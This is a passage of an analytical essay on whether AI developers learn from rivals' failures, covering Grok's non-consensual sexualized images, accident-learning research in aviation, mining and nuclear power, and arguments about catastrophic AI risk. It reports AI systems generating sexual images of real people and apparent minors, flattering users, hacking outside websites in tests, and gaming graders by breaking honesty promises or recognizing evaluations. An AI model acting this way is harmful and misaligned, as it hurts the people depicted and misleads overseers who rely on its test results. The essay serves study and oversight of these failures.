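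Developers also disagree about romance and sex. Meta's written rules once allowed some romantic chat with children, which the company later called an error. xAI deliberately built sexual companions and specified behavior that a critic would say fosters dependence. According to instructions obtained by Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI told Ani, its anime character, to be extremely jealous, expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and always be "a little horny". It told other companions to ask a fun question or tell a story if the conversation stalled.

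Companies can legitimately disagree about whether to allow much of this content, at least for adults. According to PC Gamer, Musk said in March 2026 that Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making images and video, allowed anything that was allowed in an R-rated film. One company's refusal to write erotica for adults doesn't mean every other company should refuse. Sexual pictures of real people made without their consent are different, and xAI has never publicly defended them.

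### Grok's sexualized images, 2025–26

The danger was well known by then. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image generator, and Microsoft then closed the loopholes they had relied on. The biggest AI companies have typically set strict limits on making or editing pictures of people, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

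xAI also had warnings about its own product. One person who worked on Grok's image generator told the *Post* that requests to "undress" someone were common from spring 2025, and estimated that the bot complied about 90% of the time. An X post in June about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views. In September, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged* (2025) relayed a Business Insider investigation in which 12 workers described large amounts of explicit material, including requests for sexual images of children.

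X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, two people told the *Post*. But the teams had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving.

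That month, xAI made its image-editing tools available to everyone on X. A user could give Grok a photograph and a short request and get back an altered version. This made abuse easier than with Microsoft's generator, because the real photographs and the audience were already on X. X's usual defence against child sexual abuse material, which compares uploads with a database of known illegal images, couldn't recognize a picture Grok had just made.

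The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Fortune (2026) reported that another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. In 2% of them, someone appeared to be 18 or younger, and 30 images showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

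Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That may be true, because both groups' counts included images without nudity. He also blamed occasional "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts, which is much less convincing, since people were getting these pictures with ordinary requests.

xAI's first major restriction was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called this "not a solution", and Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted. The *Post* found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app.

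St. Clair sued that month. According to PBS, she said Grok had acknowledged that she didn't consent and promised to stop, then produced more explicit images of her. A chatbot's promise is only text and doesn't change what the image generator will do next.

The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) describes the investigation's legal basis. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

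Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Companies have a reason to understate risks to a regulator, but if X believed its own report, it greatly underestimated the chance of failure when it released the tool.

Ofcom, the British regulator, said in October that its investigation was at the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok, and cites Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualized images even when users said the people in them had not consented. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The maximum would be about $330 million if Ofcom counted only the revenue of SpaceX's AI unit, at its first-quarter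 rate, or about $1.9 billion if it counted all of SpaceX's revenue.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general argued that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" and that charging for image generation simply made the abuse profitable, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The complaint also cites Grok's published system prompt, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "girl" didn't necessarily mean someone was underage. The xAI business, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such images were abhorrent and that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

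No court has ruled on the two states' claims. Both complaints rely heavily on press investigations, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of what those investigations found.

An EU ban on AI tools for making non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites offering such tools were still accessible in the EU a day later.

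### Telling haste from disagreement

Competition and values both contributed to Grok's failure. Grok had been dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps, and Musk was promoting a metric called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. In the race model, weaker teams take more risk when each team knows only its own capability. xAI was behind. But a company in a hurry could still have added a popular image editor that refused to undress people, as competitors' editors typically did.

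A developer's behavior after release is the best clue to whether it shipped a flawed product only to save time. If it did, it should fix the flaw once the problem is obvious. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days and said that launching it had been the wrong decision, which suggests haste. xAI charged for the feature, then restricted it where the law required. This suggests that xAI saw the problem mainly as a legal one, though it may also have struggled to build a working filter.

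Instructions written before launch are also strong evidence of a deliberate choice. An engineer in a rush might forget to prohibit something, but wouldn't write a rule permitting it by accident. Ani's instructions specified that she was jealous. Grok's included a direction to assume good intent, although a developer might add that line to stop a model from refusing harmless requests.

If a developer cuts its testing when a rival is about to launch and restores it when no rival is close, competition is probably causing the haste, but the developer's values are a better explanation if it omits the same safeguard from every release. To tell which, researchers would need the dates of planned and actual launches, the time allowed for testing, and the reasons managers gave for overruling objections. Companies rarely publish any of this, but the lawsuits in Virginia and Oregon could reveal some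 of it, including whether anyone at xAI proposed before December 2025 to block edits to photographs of real people, and what answer they got.

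## How other industries learn from each other's accidents

Companies in much older industries also fail to learn from one another. British Airways and Air France both flew Concorde, and in 1995 British Airways recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made those changes, as Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) recount in *Learning from Complexity*.

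Airlines, railways, banks and mines have decades of detailed records, so researchers can estimate whether one company's accident makes others safer. It seems to, but usually much less than a company's own accidents do, and the effect often depends on an outside body spreading the lesson.

### How researchers measure vicarious learning

Researchers can't observe vicarious learning directly, so they look for its effect on later accidents. They record each organization's accidents year by year and fit an equation such as:

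accident rate = a + b × (own past accidents) + c × (others' past accidents) + d × (own operating experience) + e × (year)

The coefficient b is the change in an organization's accident rate that goes with one more past accident of its own, if everything else in the equation stays the same. A negative b suggests that the organization learned from its own accidents, and a negative c that it learned from other organizations' accidents. The term with d allows for practice, since an airline may become safer simply by flying more. The term with e allows for steady changes that affect everyone, such as improving technology. The starting level is a.

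Suppose an airline's accident rate is measured per 100,000 flights, b is −0.2, and c is −0.01. One more accident at that airline would then be associated with a rate 0.2 lower, and one more at another airline with a rate 0.01 lower.

It is hard to estimate c reliably. If airlines had 50 accidents last year, an airline that had one of them could learn from 49 others, and one that had three could learn from 47. Every airline has nearly the same number to learn from, so that number varies mostly from year to year. Regulation and technology also change from year to year, and either could explain a fall in accidents.

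The coefficient b has a less obvious problem. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a common version of this method, which counts all of an organization's past successes and failures, finds learning even in random data. Between an organization's second and third failures, for example, every attempt succeeds, so the third failure comes when the count of past successes is highest for that stretch. The same happens between any two consecutive failures, so the method associates more past successes with a higher risk of failure. To balance this, it associates more past failures with a lower risk, which looks like learning.

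The paper then examined American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. The common method seemed to show that transplant centres learned from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one the same method produced in random data. A better test used the outcome of the most recent operation. If that patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of about 1.1%. This gives no sign that the surgeons learned from failure, though it doesn't prove that failure made them worse, since a centre might have had a bad month for other reasons.

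*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists well-known studies of airlines, railways and rocket launches among those that used similar methods. Their conclusions may still be right because each study varied the method, but the exact size of the effects is doubtful.

### Airlines, railways and banks

Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. Accidents involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while incidents were lesser events that affected safety or could have. They counted each airline's events over the previous three years and gave older ones less weight. This short window is close to the remedy that *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* recommends, so their results may be less distorted than those of other studies.

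One more event in the previous year was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, which is small relative to the average of about 4. The variety of causes mattered more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes behind an airline's past events was associated with about 1.7 fewer later events per 100,000 departures.

An airline executive gave an example of why having different kinds of accidents might help an airline learn. One of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on another plane's engines. The two accidents seemed unrelated, but in both cases the staff had been hurrying because the airline emphasized leaving on time so heavily. If both accidents had involved ice, the airline might simply have retrained its pilots.

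The study is much weaker evidence that airlines learn from each other. Haunschild and Sullivan measured the industry's experience by the total miles all airlines had flown, not by other airlines' accidents. Event rates fell as this total grew, but only at airlines with mixed fleets, which were usually large. These airlines may have had specialist departments to analyse industry data, or faced more pressure from regulators. But the total rises every year, so the result could also reflect better technology or new rules.

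Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railway's accident rate with its "aspiration level", roughly the rate it would consider acceptable. When the rate differed from that level, the railway benefited less from its own experience and more from other railways'. A company performing about as well as it expects may therefore have little interest in what happened to a competitor.

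Data on banks partly avoid the problem of estimating c. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that American banks gained more from failures and near-failures in their own area than from distant ones. Banks in different areas had different nearby failures to learn from in the same year, so a change in national regulation can't easily explain the result. However, the study measured bank survival, and a bank might survive partly because it picks up a failed neighbour's customers.

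### Coal mines and rockets

In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), Peter Madsen compared what mines learned from their own disasters with what they learned from others'. His data covered 938 fatal accidents at American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to his university, Brigham Young, a fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. A minor accident cut the chance of a fatal one by only 7% over the next year. After a fatal accident at one mine, the chance of another at any mine in the country fell by about 2.5–3%.

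The effect on other mines was small, but it applied to thousands of them. An average mine had a fatal accident once in 250 years, so an 85% reduction at one mine would prevent about 0.003 fatal accidents a year. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5–3% reduction nationwide would prevent about one a year.

That effect is suspiciously large, because it implies that a single accident would prevent several others over a few years. Madsen's data couldn't show how the mines learned, but the effect on other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because of tighter regulation. So part of what looks like vicarious learning may be managers obeying new rules, whether or not they had heard of the accident.

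Safety improvements after a fatal accident also faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. Madsen pointed out that 37% of mining employees leave each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of the people who were there for the accident would remain after five years (0.63⁵). The University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) gives other reasons organizations forget, including reorganizations, new executives and complacency after a long period without serious errors.

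Madsen and Vinit Desai later studied more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. After a year, organizations kept an estimated 89% of what they learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they learned from a success. At those rates, about 70% of the lessons from failure would remain after three years, compared with 4% of those from success. These figures cover what organizations learned from their own launches, not from their rivals'.

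An organization may learn little from a failure it narrowly avoids. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission succeeded and NASA barely investigated. The following year insulation broke off during the launch of Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed with its crew of seven. The investigation into the Columbia disaster led to 29 recommended changes (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organizations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers tend to count an event as a success even when only luck prevented harm.

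Other companies may never hear about a near miss. Jerker Denrell called a related problem the "undersampling of failure" in the title of a 2003 paper on vicarious learning. Suppose 100 companies skip a slow safety check, and 70 prosper while 30 close. Anyone who studies only the surviving companies will conclude that skipping the check is harmless. Similarly, AI developers can see that a rival released a model quickly and did well, but not how close it came to a disaster.

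### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generator, which normally removes heat from the reactor's coolant. The coolant heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, and coolant kept escaping.

The operators' instruments conflicted. Falling pressure suggested that the reactor was losing water, but the rising water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure, suggested that the reactor had too much. The operators apparently trusted the water level and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve, which stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

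Both the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigated. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, people in three organizations then gave warnings:

- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the reactor's core and damaged the fuel.
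- In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake.
- An engineer at another power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and his analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC.

Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told the companies running similar reactors what their operators should do.

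On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off. The operators worried that the system was filling up with water, so they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Coolant escaped for over two hours, much of the core was uncovered, and the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the emergency supply.

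Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 incident, later wrote an article titled *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. According to the NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, newspapers were reporting within months of the Three Mile Island (TMI) accident that the manufacturer's analysis of the Davis-Besse incident might have prevented the TMI accident, or made it much less serious, if operators had received the analysis in time.

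Operators only needed a clear instruction not to cut the emergency water just because the level in the pressurizer was high. Several people had worked out the danger more than a year before the accident, but the lesson never reached the people in the control room.

In 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from events at each plant with all the others. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. They also mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by helping one another.

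Outside bodies seem to matter in other industries too. *My Accident or Yours?*, a later study of railways by Dahlin and Baum, distinguishes four ways to learn from accidents. A company can analyse its own accident, copy another company's response, adopt an outside investigator's recommendations about a particular accident, or follow new regulations based on a pattern across many accidents. Only copying another company's response passes a lesson directly between competitors, and AI developers currently have to rely heavily on it.

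### How conditions differ for AI

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the airlines and publishes its findings. The Federal Aviation Administration can then order every operator of an aircraft type to fix a fault. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have also been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA. Nuclear operators must report specified events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, including many in which nobody was hurt.

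| Condition | Airlines and nuclear plants | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigators | Official bodies with access to evidence | Mostly journalists and outside researchers |
| Compulsory reporting | Includes many events that cause no injury | Mostly limited to severe harm |
| Shared equipment | Many companies use the same aircraft or reactor design | Leading developers build their own models |
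| Comparable incidents | Standard definitions, and rates per flight or year | No agreed categories, and few figures on use |
| Product change | Designs last for decades | Models often change within months |

Some AI companies share equipment, much as two airlines may fly the same jet. Microsoft's Sydney and Snap's My AI both ran on OpenAI's technology, so a flaw that one company found in the model could well have affected the other. OpenAI and Anthropic build separate models, so a specific fault is less likely to carry over, though a method of testing for it may. Huang and Cai found that even models built from the same base can give in to users on different questions.

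Lessons also go out of date faster when products change quickly. The advice from Davis-Besse still applied to Three Mile Island 18 months later because the reactors were similar. In that time a chatbot developer may update its model several times, and a fix for one version may not work on the next. Lessons about how to test a product or approve a change should last longer than lessons about a particular model.

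Comparable records make research possible, but they don't remove every doubt. Haunschild and Sullivan had detailed official reports on every event, yet couldn't tell whether pilots were making fewer errors or investigators had become less inclined to blame them. AI researchers have much worse data, with nothing like the hundreds of fatal accidents in Madsen's study, and they rarely know how many conversations took place for each one that went wrong.

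Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) points out that as aviation becomes safer, there are fewer accidents to learn from, and recommends learning from ordinary operations as well. AI developers have an advantage here because they hold records of enormous numbers of ordinary conversations. Within the limits of users' privacy, they could search these records for early signs that their own systems share a rival's failure, without waiting for a scandal.

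### Which findings carry over

The exact figures from other industries probably don't apply to AI. A death in a mine shocks everyone who works there, and an embarrassing chatbot failure shouldn't be expected to reduce later failures by 85%. But AI developers plausibly also learn more from their own failures than from a competitor's. OpenAI's parental controls, for example, came soon after a lawsuit against OpenAI, not after the earlier one against Character.AI.

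The finding that banks learned most from nearby failures may also apply to AI developers, if "nearby" refers to similar products rather than location. A company selling a general assistant could see a lawsuit over a companion app as another industry's problem.

AI developers are at least as likely as mine operators to forget what they learned from a failure. Safety staff leave, as three senior employees did at xAI shortly before it released its image-editing tools to everyone on X. Retraining a model can also undo a fix even when every employee remembers the lesson, a problem mines don't have.

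xAI might learn something from the airline whose two accidents both came from hurrying. An unauthorized prompt edit caused one of Grok's failures in 2025, and a faulty code update caused another. Fixing each cause separately would miss what they had in common, which was that a change reached the public without an adequate check. But Haunschild and Sullivan found that the largest airlines didn't benefit from varied causes, so big AI developers might not either.

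The railway result is harder to apply to AI developers. Most haven't said what rate of flattery or false answers they consider acceptable, so outsiders can't tell whether a company is studying its rivals because it has missed a target.

Whether an AI equivalent of the nuclear institute would help depends on why a developer repeats a failure. In a 2018 research review, Kristina Dahlin, You-Ta Chuang and Thomas Roulet grouped the influences on learning from failure into opportunity, motivation and ability. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the opportunity because nobody had sent them the lesson. A shared institute could give AI developers that opportunity by collecting detailed accounts and tests from each company and sending them to the others. It would have done less about Grok 4.1, since xAI already knew the model had become more sycophantic and released it anyway.

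## What small repeated failures say about severe ones

The accident at Three Mile Island wrecked a reactor, but the nuclear companies survived to found an institute and share what they had learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think a bad enough failure of advanced AI would leave nobody to do this. Their book argues that if anyone builds AI smarter than people, humanity will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

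If some failures can't be corrected afterwards, developers have to learn from milder ones how to prevent them. How well they have learned from those so far might indicate how well they will handle the severe ones.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's 2022 MIRI essay *AGI Ruin* describes a "first critical try", the first time anyone operates an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. One of his examples is an AI that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Engineers normally solve hard problems by failing, finding out why and trying again, but they could not try again after failing on this one.

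Yudkowsky wrote that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, whose failures they would survive. He doubts that this will be enough, but many of his critics think it might be. They disagree mostly about how much of that information will still apply to strong systems.

A developer that plans to correct an AI after launch depends on the AI, and the software around it, still accepting corrections. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky illustrates this problem with Viking 1, a NASA spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Engineers could send it new software, but if the system that received the software broke, nobody could go and fix it. Something like this happened in 1982, when a faulty command overwrote data the lander used to aim its antenna, and NASA lost contact for good.

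Several developers might each make a first critical try. Yudkowsky expected five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Suppose each of the six has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake, which is far more optimistic than his own view. The chance that at least one group makes such a mistake is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) if the mistakes are independent, and 10% if all six share exactly the same flaws. One careful developer is therefore not enough, and a lesson known only inside one company provides very little protection.

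### The pessimistic inference

The argument from small failures to severe ones has five steps:

1. Some failures of advanced AI could not be corrected afterwards.
2. Developers must therefore learn to prevent them from milder failures.
3. Developers have often repeated a rival's mild failure, even when the lesson was public, cheap to apply and embarrassing to ignore.
4. The lessons that would prevent a severe failure will be harder to see and cost more to apply.
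5. Developers will therefore miss more of them.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares stress AI companies' lack of understanding more than their lack of attention. Their examples of failures include sycophancy, which was still a problem months after several notorious cases, and Grok calling itself MechaHitler. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers knew every part of the spacecraft and could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies, by contrast, mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. "They're not close enough to learn from their mistakes," they write. They compare the companies to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury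 was the poison.

The comparison with NASA is a little unfair to the companies, because OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to one reward signal, and xAI traced Grok's posts to three lines of its prompt. Those explanations are useful, but they cover only what engineers put into the model or its prompt. An explanation of how the model turned those inputs into behaviour would be closer to what NASA knew about its wiring.

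The third step is weaker than it sounds because, although Bard's mistake about a telescope and Grok 4.1's sycophancy fit it well, many other repeated failures had a common cause and no good remedy. This is only partly reassuring, since a severe problem nobody knows how to fix would be as dangerous as one somebody overlooked.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would learn the right lesson from a disaster. They suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that they should hurry to build better AI for defence. They point out that after COVID-19, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. Arguments about the research also became more political.

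### Would companies be more careful with a catastrophe?

The simplest reply is that companies tolerate small failures because these do them little harm. Google survived the Bard advertisement, and OpenAI reversed the update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days. It would be odd for a company to spend as much on preventing a silly answer as on preventing thousands of deaths. On this view, failures like those of Tay and Grok are weak evidence about a company's precautions against catastrophe.

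*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* starts from a blunt version of this reply, that technology companies are unlikely to kill all of humanity because it isn't profitable. The reviewer was less sure after reading the book, though not convinced by it.

Profit is a weaker protection than this suggests, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If waiting would cost it $2 billion in lost sales, it can expect to make more money by taking the risk. Fear of death also restrains executives, but only those who believe the danger is real. And in the race model described earlier, teams cut safety even though the disaster would harm them too.

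Harm to vulnerable users is an awkward case for the reply that companies repeat only failures they can tolerate. The seriousness of the harm did not make OpenAI learn quickly from a competitor. After a family sued Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, nearly a year passed before OpenAI introduced parental controls, and it did so only after a family sued it too. Companies might still take a risk to millions of people more seriously than a risk to a few, especially if they expected governments to hold them responsible.

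### Biological misuse, where companies acted early

Safeguards against biological weapons are the best evidence for the reply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra filters to block help with making such weapons, although it had not established that the model was capable enough to need them. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice make such weapons.

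Both companies made some sacrifices before any known disaster. OpenAI did so less than three months after its flattering update, which it released without a sycophancy test that could have blocked it. OpenAI was therefore careless about one risk and cautious about another in the same year. Anyone who judged its biological safeguards by its record on flattery would have been too pessimistic.

This is weaker evidence that rivals learn from one another. Anthropic and OpenAI had both already written safety policies that called for stronger protections once a model reached a certain level of biological capability, and their models approached that level at about the same time. So OpenAI might have done the same even if Anthropic had done nothing.

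Biological misuse is also relatively easy to guard against. People understood the danger long before chatbots existed, and biologists can write test questions before a model is released. A filter can block some dangerous answers without changing what the model has learned. But the absence of an attack doesn't show that the filters work, since few people try to make such weapons and most who try would fail anyway.

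Companies can also weaken such protections later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened their safety policies with competitors in mind. These protections would face a real test if keeping one meant losing customers to a company without it.

### Practice on small failures

Small failures might also be useful practice. A developer that has had to withdraw a model for flattering users has learned how to restore an old version quickly, and that failing some tests should block a launch. It will need both lessons for more dangerous models. If developers prevented every small failure, they might reach the first critical try without ever having handled an emergency.

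Experience with small failures helps only if later failures resemble them. *AGI Ruin* gives reasons to think the worst ones won't. Some problems may not appear until a model is intelligent enough to be dangerous. For example, a model can't behave well to deceive its developer until it understands that the developer is watching. Other problems may return after an early fix seemed to remove them. Researchers could try to produce such problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, produce them in a realistic form, and find solutions that still worked on a much smarter system.

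*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses the analogy of an inventor who has studied steam-powered pumps and sets out to build the first steam vehicle, and who will die if it goes wrong. The inventor learned a good deal about steam from the pumps, but not about brakes, which pumps don't need.

Current models can be reassuring without settling whether future ones will be safe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned, meaning that they broadly want what people would want them to, but he remains very worried about future ones.

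### Models that please the grader

Researchers at competing companies are already studying one problem of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's answers. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards doing the task well, both kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

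*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is following its developer's wishes or seeking a high score. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing a task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to be honest. Both copies would do what the leadership prefers if the model follows its developer's wishes, and what the grader rewards if it seeks a high score.

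They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was mostly honest when it believed honesty would score well. A developer that saw only the 9% figure might have thought it had trained an honest model. The researchers put the beliefs into training documents partly because a capable model may recognize a test if the prompt states what the grader prefers. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and chose the answer it thought the testers wanted.

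OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. But the problem also appears outside OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. Here researchers at one developer were using a competitor's published finding before the problem had caused a disaster.

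GPT-4o's flattery is a related failure, since the model learned to please the people who clicked thumbs-up. It gives some support to the argument that small failures are practice for severe ones, because it shows developers how a reward can teach a model to seek approval. But users could see the flattery and complain. It is harder to detect the problem in a model that pleases its grader, because the model looks best when someone is checking it.

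### Forecasting what training will spread

Developers now also cooperate on research into how training shapes a model's traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Its seven authors, led by Teun van der Weij, come from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Pleasing the grader is an obvious trait to measure. Højmark and colleagues expect it to grow with continued reinforcement learning because it earns high scores on many kinds of task, so all developers could face the problem as they expand this training. The seven authors developed the method together, but the wider claims about how such research will reduce risk are Apollo's alone.

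Two other papers from November 2026 use similar ideas. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for how much weight a behaviour gains from each batch of training:

gain = k × π × A

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, A is how far those answers score above average, and k is a constant for the training method. Suppose a harmless habit appears in 50% of answers and scores 0.1 above average, while a dangerous trick appears in 1% and scores 1.0 above average. The habit gains 0.05k and the trick only 0.01k, although the trick scores ten times as far above average. If the trick spreads to 10% of answers and still scores 1.0 above average, its gain rises to 0.10k. A developer that looked only at how often each behaviour appeared early on could easily miss the trick, but one that also measured A would have some warning.

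A trait can spread without being rewarded. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded only the quality of an action, but an unrelated trait still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions. The trait could not spread if no action showed it.

These methods can forecast the spread of behaviour that a model already shows occasionally. They are much less useful for predicting severe failures that become possible only in a more capable model, which are the kind that worry Yudkowsky. Apollo has reached a similar view of ordinary testing. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, it wrote that tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", and that it would now concentrate on how training shapes behaviour.

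### What would favour each view

*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* repeats a complaint that the case for AI catastrophe can't be proved wrong. Mechanize, the company behind the essay, has a stake in the matter, since its critics say its work will destroy the world. People who accept the case and people who reject it disagree about things that could be seen before a first critical try, although nobody can observe the try itself and then compare notes.

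The pessimistic inference would gain support if developers repeated serious failures as readily as embarrassing ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models hacked outside websites during internal security tests (Sam, 2026, *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*). Other developers now have a clear warning, and isolating a test environment from the internet is an ordinary precaution. If a third company's models escaped the same way in 2027, it would be hard to call the failure tolerable or to blame it on the lack of a remedy.

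The reply that companies take catastrophes more seriously than small failures would be stronger if a company kept an expensive safeguard after a rival had dropped it, or delayed a profitable model because of another company's near miss. Statements of concern are weaker evidence than such actions. According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders, but no chief executives. Employees of rival companies evidently share this concern, but the letter doesn't commit any of those companies to slow down.

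The best evidence on the practice argument would come from forecasts made before training. Researchers could use a current model to predict how often its more capable successor will side with its grader, publish the prediction, and then run the test that Højmark and colleagues designed. Accurate predictions over several generations, at more than one company, would show that experience carries over at least from one model to its successor. If a successor passed the usual tests for honesty but sided with the grader much more often than predicted, that would favour the view that severe failures can stay hidden.
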